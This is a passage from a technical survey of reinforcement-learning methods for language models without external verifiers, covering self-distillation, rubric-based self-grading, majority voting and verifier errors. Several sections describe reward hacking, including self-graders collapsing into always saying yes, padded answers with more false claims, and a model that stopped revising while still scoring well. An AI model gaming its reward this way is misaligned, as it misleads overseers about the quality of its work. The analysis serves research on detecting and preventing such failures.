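Self-distillation depends heavily on the text given to the self-teacher. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a reference solution with a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The exact gaps mean little, because the test had only 30 problems and each figure comes from the best checkpoint on that same test. The token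 advantages are more informative. The reference solution produced negative advantages almost everywhere, even on a fully correct response, because it used different wording and notation, so much of the penalty was for style. The critique concentrated the penalty near the error.

### What the student cannot know

A more basic problem with a self-teacher is that the student will never see the extra information when it is deployed. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that students trained with OPSD began to cite a "reference solution" that wasn't in their prompt. These citations became more frequent during training, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

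They also proved that some of the gap between student and teacher can't be closed. If $R$ is the private information, the OPSD loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}^{*}$, is the student's distance from the teacher's token probabilities averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have been given. Training can reduce this distance. The second part, which the student's learning cannot change, is the mutual information between the next token and the private solution, meaning how much the teacher's choice of token depends on which solution it was given.

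If a problem has two equally common solutions, a teacher given the first might assign the opening word "Let" a probability of 0.9, and a teacher given the second might assign it 0.1. The student is given neither solution, so it can do no better than 0.5, and its forward KL divergence from either teacher stays at about 0.37 however long it trains. The updates are harmless on average, but each one moves the student towards one particular solution, and Yang and colleagues argue that this eventually teaches the student to guess at hidden text. If they are right, using a single reference answer should be especially troublesome for open-ended tasks, which have many more than two good answers.

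Students may not be learning from the private solution at all. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li et al., 2026) reports that OPSD's usual loss caps each token's contribution so tightly that it moves the student away from the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 26.3% to 49.6% on the 2024 AIME as its divergence from the teacher grew. Without the cap, students moved towards the teacher and got worse. The proposed explanation is that a model which has already read the solution rarely needs words like "wait", so copying it shortens the student's reasoning and moving away from it lengthens that reasoning.

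He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.8%, and still reached 71.5% when the teacher read the solution to an unrelated problem. This is strong evidence that the content of the solution contributed little in their setting. However, they tested only three Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off, on one mathematics test of 30 problems, with one training seed. The result also can't explain everything about self-teachers, since SDPO's gains often came with shorter responses than GRPO's.

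### Training the teacher as well

Neither SDPO nor OPSD trains the teacher to make better use of the extra context it is given. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that this limits the student, because as the student learns the easy corrections, its probabilities with and without the feedback become more alike and the teacher provides less training signal. In their SDPO run on LiveCodeBench, the gap between the teacher's scores for correct and incorrect responses shrank rapidly. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), therefore alternates between training the teacher and training the student.

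The method starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the reward is $r$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. VPD uses the current student as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so a success counts about 22,000 times as much as a failure. A student that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would have a target that succeeds on more than 99%. The trouble is that nobody can compute $Z(x)$ without going through every possible response. The teacher $q$, which has read the feedback $\mathcal{C}$, serves as an approximation to this target.

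The E-step (for "expectation", a name from statistics) improves the approximation. It scores each response by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student:

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log q(y \mid x, \mathcal{C}) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

It then trains the teacher like a classifier that must put successes $y^{+}$ above a threshold $\delta$ and failures $y^{-}$ below it:

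$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\tilde r(y^{+}) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\delta - \tilde r(y^{-}))\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and the threshold $\delta$ is halfway between the average score of the successes and that of the failures. If a successful response has a log-ratio of +4 and a failed one has −6, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their scores are 0.4 and −0.6, and the threshold is −0.1. Each score is 0.5 from the threshold on the correct side, which gives each response a 62% probability of being classified correctly, so training continues to push the scores apart. Ordinary preference training compares two responses in the same context, but here each response comes with its own feedback, so VPD has to classify them one at a time.

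The M-step (for "maximisation") is SDPO's update with the improved teacher. It holds the teacher fixed and minimises the reverse KL at every token of the student's responses. Both steps use the same responses, and the teacher and student share one set of weights, differing only in their prompts. The best schedule was one E-step for every five M-steps. With this schedule, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.34% on SciKnowEval, a benchmark of science questions, compared with 70.21% with one E-step for every M-step and 69.27% with one for every ten. Keeping the teacher close to the original model instead of the current student lowered the chemistry score from 81.88% to 76.34%.

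The main results, in per cent, are these:

| Test and model | Feedback | Untrained | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | Errors and failed tests | 28.05 | 45.61 | 47.33 | 49.62 |
| SciKnowEval, Qwen3-8B | A successful response | 47.90 | 73.11 | 74.44 | 77.15 |
| SciKnowEval, Qwen3-8B | Self-critique | 47.90 | 73.11 | 74.87 | 78.14 |
| SciKnowEval, Qwen3-4B-Base | As for Qwen3-8B | 41.06 | 74.49 | Collapsed to 0 | 63.95 |

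(GRPO doesn't use the feedback, so its SciKnowEval figure for Qwen3-8B is the same in both rows.)

VPD also led on average for two other models on SciKnowEval, with 74.34% against GRPO's 69.81% for Qwen3-1.7B and 70.80% against 65.71% for OLMo3-7B. With self-critique, Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.01%, against 67.53% for SDPO. Three simpler ways of mixing the teacher's signal with GRPO's in a single update scored between 44.85% and 47.52% on LiveCodeBench, so the alternation seems to help. However, I would not rely much on the programming result to estimate the size of the gain.

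The lead over SDPO is 2.3 points here, but only 0.8 points when measured against the 48.8% that Hübotter and colleagues report from their own SDPO run. Training also takes 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

SDPO and VPD did worse on mathematics. GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH-500, while SDPO collapsed and VPD only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that one flawed step in the teacher's guidance is enough to spoil a derivation, whereas GRPO reinforces only responses that end in the right answer. The likely problem with base models is that the teacher can't use the feedback in its prompt, because these models haven't been trained to follow instructions.

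The paper also gives a proof that alternating the two steps never lowers the training objective. The proof treats one term as constant during the M-step, but that term is an average over the student's own responses, so it changes as the student does unless the teacher is already perfect. Because of this gap, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

For the pregnancy question, VPD's important limitation is that its E-step has to know which responses succeeded. Even the "self-critique" depends on an answer key, because the model receives the correct multiple-choice letter along with its failed attempt, and then explains what went wrong. VPD makes better use of a verifier but still needs one. A trainer could substitute a judge's verdicts, but the teacher would then learn to separate the responses the judge accepts from those it rejects, even where the judge is wrong.

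### Showing the teacher the rubric

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) replaces a judge's scores during training with a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with the rubric in its prompt. The student sees only the question and writes one response. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the rubric warns against ibuprofen, the teacher should give that word a low probability where the student is about to write it.

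The method works only if the model answers better when it can see the rubric. A 7-billion-parameter model met 78% of the weighted medical criteria with the rubric and 33% without it. Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on four models, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's training judge and the stronger GPT-5.4 to grade the final responses. Their method gained an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. They call this parity, which seems right because most runs used a single seed. GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical training alone.

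An audit of the 7-billion-parameter model's medical answers found a larger difference. Before training, a response made 15.8 checkable claims on average, and 30.5% of them were false. GRPO raised these figures to 38.4 claims and 45.1%, and self-distillation raised them to 25.8 claims and 35.1%. False claims per response therefore rose from about 5 to about 17 with GRPO and about 9 with self-distillation. These numbers are approximate because a language model checked the claims. Still, removing the judge from training seems to have reduced the padding without preventing it.

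The student recovered only about 20% of the improvement that the teacher gained from seeing the rubric in medicine, and 11% in science. We would expect this from Yang and colleagues' argument, since a student can learn that doctors care about warning signs in general but can't know what a particular hidden rubric requires. The teachers of reasoning models also mentioned the rubric in their thinking, so Rezaei and colleagues had to exclude those tokens from training.

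The frozen teacher also limits what the model can learn, because putting a criterion in the prompt won't help much if the model doesn't understand it. One of the four models gained nothing on HealthBench from self-distillation but gained 3.4 points from GRPO. With a stronger training judge, GRPO beat self-distillation in science by 39.2% to 35.9% and tied with it in medicine. Someone who can afford a good judge may still prefer GRPO, though its responses remained longer.

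### Asking a model from another family

A self-teacher shares the student's misconceptions. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) instead uses a separate model, usually from a different family, and needs neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The paper calls this model a verifier, but it is a teacher because its token probabilities supply the training signal. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the teacher, and GRPO compares these rewards position by position across the responses in a group. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the method matches the two models' tokens by their characters.

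This reward looks like the one derived above, but it leaves out the student's own log-probability. Rearranging the earlier equation shows what follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_T(a \mid h)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Maximising the left side brings the student closer to the teacher, but it also rewards low entropy. In the limit, the student would always write the text to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. GRPO's penalty on drift from the starting model discourages this, and Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, though they did not test long training runs.

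Models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on open-ended instructions, won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their own starting points, counting ties as half. Two language-model judges compared the responses on 805 prompts. In a control test, the smallest Qwen model won 55.8% of comparisons after training with a teacher whose weights were random, and 59.2% to 70.0% after training with real teachers. The teacher's knowledge therefore matters, but the lowest win rates in the overall range, from 52.5% to 55.0%, are no higher than what the random teacher produced on that one model.

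Gorbett and Shirazi also say that the method matches preference training with DPO on one model, yet it won only 44.0% of those comparisons, up from 40.8% before training, so most of the gap remained. A more serious concern is that the reward measures how predictable a response is to the teacher. Advice to take paracetamol and lie down in a dark room is a common reply to a question about a headache, so a teacher that fails to account for the pregnancy would still assign it a high probability.

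### Scoring a reference answer instead of the response

In the last approach, the policy writes its reasoning, and the trainer measures how probable that reasoning makes a known good answer. For the pregnancy question, reasoning that identifies pre-eclampsia should make the words "blood pressure" in a doctor's answer much more likely. The policy itself supplies the probabilities, so this approach needs a reference answer but no separate teacher.

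Two early versions, VeriFree and RLPR, average over all the tokens of the reference answer. VeriFree uses log-probabilities and RLPR uses plain probabilities. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) points out that both averages work poorly for long answers, because few of the tokens, often only 2% or 3%, depend much on the reasoning. With log-probabilities, a token that drops from very unlikely to extremely unlikely can also change the average more than all the tokens that depend on the reasoning combined.

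Their method, DRO, gives more weight to the tokens that respond to the reasoning. The reward for the reasoning $c_i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\pi(y_j \mid x, c_i, y_{<j})\big)$$

where $y_j$ is a token of the reference answer, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its probability across the rollout group, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the weights favour variable tokens. Clipping ignores changes among probabilities that are already very high or very low. The weighting is gentler than it looks. A probability can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, and $\omega$ is at most 2 in these experiments, so no token counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as one that never changes. Clipping may therefore do a good part of the work.

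A good score for the reasoning doesn't guarantee a good final answer. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to revise scientific paragraphs, it sometimes stopped revising and still received high rewards. They responded by using rubrics as gates. The original model writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and training skips a rollout group if all its responses fail the same criterion or if its highest-reward responses fail too many criteria. A final filter keeps only prompts on which the reasoning makes a clear difference to the reference answer.

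Win rates against the untrained model, where 50% means no improvement, were as follows:

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree's average log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| RLPR's average probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Rubric score | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| DRO's weighted probability | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The same with rubric gates | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| Full DRO, with the prompt filter | 63.7% | 57.6% |

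Xu and colleagues ran every reward under GRPO, so the table compares the rewards, not the complete VeriFree and RLPR methods. In paragraph revision, the gates improved results more than the new weighting did. Adding the rubric marks to the reward, instead of using them as gates, gave worse results and again produced a model that revised nothing. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the gains were small, at 2.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

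DRO can't be used for a task like creative writing, where no reference answer exists, and it rewards the policy for only one good answer per prompt. The quality of that answer also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the references instead of people, the win rates fell to 57.4% and 55.1%. Flawed reasoning can also raise the probability of a good answer, for instance by mentioning the right words for the wrong reasons. The gates offer limited protection against this, because the policy's starting model writes and applies the criteria and may have the same blind spots as the policy.

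## Can a model's critique of its own work be its reward?

In Variational Policy Distillation, self-critique only informed a self-teacher. Other methods go further than that and than DRO's rubric gates, using a model's grades of its own responses as the main reward. They can work without a stronger judge. One objection is that a model that tells the pregnant woman to take paracetamol and lie down will probably also grade that answer highly.

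### Why judging can be easier than answering

The objection is weaker if the grader has information or computation that the writer lacked. Once the model sees a doctor's criterion such as "urges a blood pressure check today", it only has to check whether its answer does that. More computation can also help, since a grader can compare several responses or vote several times on the same one.

Dividing the judgement into parts also makes it easier. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, whether responses followed the instructions in a prompt. When it gave one verdict on the whole response, it recognised only 47.7% of the fully compliant ones. When it judged each instruction separately, it recognised 87.3% of the instructions that a response had followed. It also caught a slightly higher share of failures, 71.7% compared with 66.2%.

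Averaging the marks reduces the noise. A yes-or-no mark has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $K$ marks with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. With four criteria, the standard deviation is at most 0.25, compared with at most 0.5 for a single verdict. But if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion, averaging does not reduce that error.

In Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022), a model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to a list of written principles, and a model's comparisons replaced human labels of harmfulness. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model score its own responses, then trained it with DPO to prefer the high-scoring ones. The model improved at both following instructions and grading. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites later work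 which found that such training can accumulate bias. Newer methods mostly try to prevent this by giving the grader more information.

### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, describes a self-critique reward for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Supervised training on preference data first gives the model a basic ability to judge. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the same model then compares them in pairs and ranks them against a set of rubrics.

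The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and forbid explaining why the response is good, because either might raise a judge's score. Kimi's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own preferences.

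The rewards $r_i$ then enter this loss, which training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses in the group, $\bar r$ is their average reward and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated them. The bracket is zero when a response's log-probability has changed by $(r_i - \bar r)/\tau$. If $\tau$ were 1, a response that scored 0.5 above the average would have a target probability about 1.65 times its old one, and a larger $\tau$ would make the change smaller. As in GRPO, only differences in reward within the group matter.

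Throughout training, Kimi Team keeps updating the critic with the policy's latest responses to mathematics, programming and other tasks with verifiable rewards, together with their objective results. DeepSeek-V4 relies on human annotations for the same purpose.

Kimi Team admits that these rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, because they penalise phrases like "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer. This could be a problem for the pregnancy question, where a good response says that the symptoms may mean pre-eclampsia and that only an examination can confirm it.

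Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons in Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, compared with 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' training differed in many ways, so we can't tell from these results how much the critic contributed.

### Does judgement carry over from checkable tasks?

Kimi's loop relies on the assumption that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics and code also gets better at judging advice and stories. This is plausible for skills such as spotting a contradiction or an ignored requirement, which are useful in all these tasks. It is less plausible for skills such as judging whether a reply would reassure a frightened patient, which a critic can't learn from mathematics problems. Kimi Team presents the transfer as part of the design, not as a measured result.

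Ye and colleagues ran a related experiment in medicine. They collected 1,000 of GPT-4.1's judgments of whether a response met a criterion and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce them. A program can check whether the judgments match. Training improved the models' agreement with physicians, measured by macro F1 (a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria). The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 0.670 to 0.684 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.627 to 0.651.

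Ye and colleagues then mixed this grading practice with ordinary self-graded training. The smaller model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 0.354 to 0.380, but the larger model's score fell. They suspect that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra objective interfered with its training. Even practice on the same kind of grading helped only the smaller model, so I would expect practice on mathematics, which is further removed from medical advice, to help less.

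### Self-grading with a physician's rubric

In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. The current policy graded its own responses against the physicians' rubrics, one criterion at a time, so the grader changed whenever the policy did. GPT-4.1 graded the final test, which consisted of 1,000 harder conversations.

The original model scored 0.147. Training with a frozen copy of it as the grader raised the score to 0.446. Using the current policy as the grader instead raised it to between 0.486 and 0.500, depending on how much randomness the grader used. GPT-5 scored 0.462. Using one model as both policy and grader also halved the number of GPUs needed and shortened each training step by 25% to 35%.

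The self-grader was lenient, giving the untrained model's responses 0.288, nearly twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. GRPO cancels uniform leniency, which may be why the leniency did little damage. The grader's agreement with physicians didn't fall during training, although it wasn't directly trained to grade.

These gains are large and held up when checked with a stronger model. But responses grew until they reached the length limit, and their communication quality fell as they became less concise and clear. The training and test conversations both come from HealthBench, so the model may have learned what the benchmark's rubric writers tend to ask for.

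### When the grader learns to say yes

A grader that changes with the policy can also fail badly. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on prompts with requirements about length, format and keywords. A program can check these requirements, so the researchers knew the true score, but the training reward came from a language model's answers to a checklist.

When the policy graded itself without safeguards, its true score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. The same weights write and grade the responses, so training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the grader more permissive, and nothing in the reward favours improving the responses. Once the grader outputs yes for every response, the rewards are all equal and learning stops.

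Their method, Soft-SVeRL, adds two terms to the objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

The term $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual reward for good responses. The term $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ rewards correct grading, partly on examples with known labels and partly on the policy's recent responses. The grader votes several times on each item, and a recent response becomes a training example only if at least 75% or at most 37.5% of the votes are yes. The last term, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$, penalises yes votes on responses that fail some part of the checklist. This also discourages some correct yes votes, and a penalty weight of 0.5 worked less well than 0.1.

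| Grader during training | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the untrained model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The policy, with all safeguards and eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact program | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points, while a better outside judge produced a gain of 8 to 10. The gaps between these results are approximate because the runs differ in length.

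The frozen copy brought no gain here, although a frozen grader tripled the HealthBench score. Model size may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that these checklists only restate what the prompt asks for, whereas a physician's rubric contains medical knowledge that the policy is never given.

HealthBench's negative criteria may also have protected Ye and colleagues' self-grader. Their score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights. With the earlier rubric for the pregnancy question (weights 5, 3 and −2), a grader that marks every criterion as met gives (5 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.75, less than the 1 that a safe and complete answer earns.

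### Building a reference from several attempts

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own responses to create a rubric when nobody has written one. The policy answers a prompt eight times. A frozen copy of the original model, called the anchor, merges the eight responses into one and turns the result into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o then marks each of the eight responses against the criteria, and a response's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

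The merged answer is meant to be better than any single attempt. For the pregnancy question, one response might mention blood pressure, another might warn against ibuprofen and a third might list further symptoms. Merging seems to do more than pick the most common answer. On MATH-500, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's merged answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86.3% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, merging produced the correct answer even though all eight attempts were wrong.

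The HealthBench scores were as follows:

| Model | Untrained | Eight responses merged, no training | Compute as Teacher | Training on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

A single response from the trained models does better than the merged answers of the untrained ones. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so the method isn't pure self-grading, and some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o overrates. In a separate test with a different evaluator, the Llama model reached 0.54 with marks from a 70-billion-parameter judge and 0.48 with marks from an 8-billion-parameter judge.

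Jayalath and colleagues don't give the anchor the original question, because including it made almost no difference in an early test on mathematics. The prompts for writing the criteria and for judging also leave the question out, so if none of the eight responses takes the pregnancy into account, no later step can introduce it. The method also stops improving the policy once the eight responses become alike, because merging them then adds little.

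### Errors that every sample shares

If all of a model's attempts contain the same mistake, any method that relies on their agreement will treat the mistake as correct. Majority voting is the simplest such method and the easiest to study. The policy answers a mathematics problem many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 9 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one and 2 give something else. Under GRPO with a majority-vote reward, each response in the wrong majority gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct response gets −1.13. The next vote will probably be even more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

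*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on problems from the 2025 AIME, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its responses rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. A larger model in *From the Inside Out* (2026) also became more consistent without a matching gain in accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with problem difficulty.

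*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. All of them improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. When the decline began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on small datasets avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the AIME result. The weaker model in that experiment may explain the difference.

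Voting nevertheless works surprisingly often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of prompts instead of single ones. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the other prompts in the batch account for the rest. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

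Independent errors partly cancel. Over 100 prompts, their sum grows only about tenfold, whereas a push that all the prompts share grows a hundredfold. As the batch gets larger, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from true answers, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct updates, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each points in a common direction across prompts. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the misdirection vanishes however many votes are wrong.

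The measurements support this. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that favoured short responses destroyed it.

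This argument works well for voting on varied mathematics problems, though Wilson and colleagues found that training on true answers still gave better final results. It works poorly for self-graded advice, because a judge that prefers long, confident or familiar-sounding responses makes the same error on every prompt, and a larger batch won't cancel it. In the same experiments, a learned reward model and a reward for confidence both fell measurably short of the true direction.

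### Do self-graded gains survive a stronger judge?

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained a model to write research plans and had people evaluate them. A language model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. A frozen copy of the original model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, graded the plans. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient, and passed the item only if it found no violation. Plans over 750 words received a penalty.

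Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other plans. This is some of the best evidence for self-grading, because no language model took part in the final judgement.

The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but the scores of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have wrongly raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never saw plans from later in training.

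The grader was also worse at some criteria than others. It scored the plans as more cost-efficient as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them as less so. The experts' judgements fit Claude's scores, since they preferred the trained model's plans for soundness in 72.5% of comparisons but for feasibility in only 36.4%. This gives some reason to doubt Kimi's assumption too, because a model can judge one criterion well and another badly.

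### Giving the grader an anchor

Freezing the grader keeps it from collapsing into always answering yes, because training can no longer make it more permissive. But the policy can still learn what a frozen grader overrates, as it did with the research plans. A frozen grader also can't improve with the policy, which may be why Ye and colleagues got better results from a changing one. Using a different model as the grader helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's.

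Using information from outside the model addresses the shared errors more directly. Physicians' rubrics and published papers bring in knowledge that the policy may lack. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses checks with external tools to weight the votes, so a popular wrong answer can lose to a less common one that passes the checks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also covers methods that only refine the vote, for example by stepping in when the correct answer starts to disappear from it. It points out that the rewards in these methods still depend on the model's own answers.

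Trainers can also mix in checkable tasks, as Kimi does for its critic and Soft-SVeRL does with its labelled examples. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks to test the grading criteria. The policy proposes criteria for good reasoning on mathematics problems, and a separate frozen model marks whether each response meets them. A criterion counts only if some responses meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass this test.

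They report better results than from training on correct answers alone. A criterion that merely rewards the policy's habits should fail the test, because it won't predict which answers are right. Applying the same test to the pregnancy question would require a record of which advice turned out well for patients.

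## Can a training run reveal that its own verifier is being hacked?

A trainer who suspects that a policy is exploiting its reward can go back through the records of the run, which hold every prompt, response, reward and update. With so much data, it is natural to expect reward hacking to leave some trace. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that it need not. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a verifier's verdict is the reward.)

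### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In their model, a verifier accepts or rejects each response, and every response is correct, an accepted error or rejected. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let the hacked share $q$ be the fraction of accepted responses that are errors. The policy then gives a correct response with probability $p_G = p(1-q)$ and an accepted error with probability $p_H = pq$. Training maximises $p$ regardless of how $q$ changes.

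Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5. The average reward rises by 50%, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability of an accepted error rises from 0.04 to 0.30.

A growing hacked share doesn't always reduce correctness. If $q$ had risen only to 0.2, correct responses would have gone up to 0.48. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls exactly when

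$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. In the first example, using the average values of $p$ and $q$ over the change, the loss is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the gain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so correctness drops by 0.06.

### What makes the hacked share grow

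The balance between correct responses and accepted errors shifts even though the verifier gives both the same reward. All responses share the policy's parameters, so an update that favours one response changes the probabilities of others.

Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average scores of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. A group's score is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, so it points in the direction that makes the group more probable. Let $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, which rises and falls with the hacked share. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, then

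$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

and the hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term, which is never negative, hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more as they become more common.

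The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the direction from rejected responses to correct ones also leads from correct ones to accepted errors. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers that list more warning signs. Rejected answers to the pregnancy question list hardly any, correct answers list several, and accepted errors list a great many, some of them invented. A policy that learns to list more warning signs will first improve and then start producing the accepted errors. Leakage is negative if accepted errors lack whatever separates correct answers from rejected ones, such as the advice to check blood pressure.

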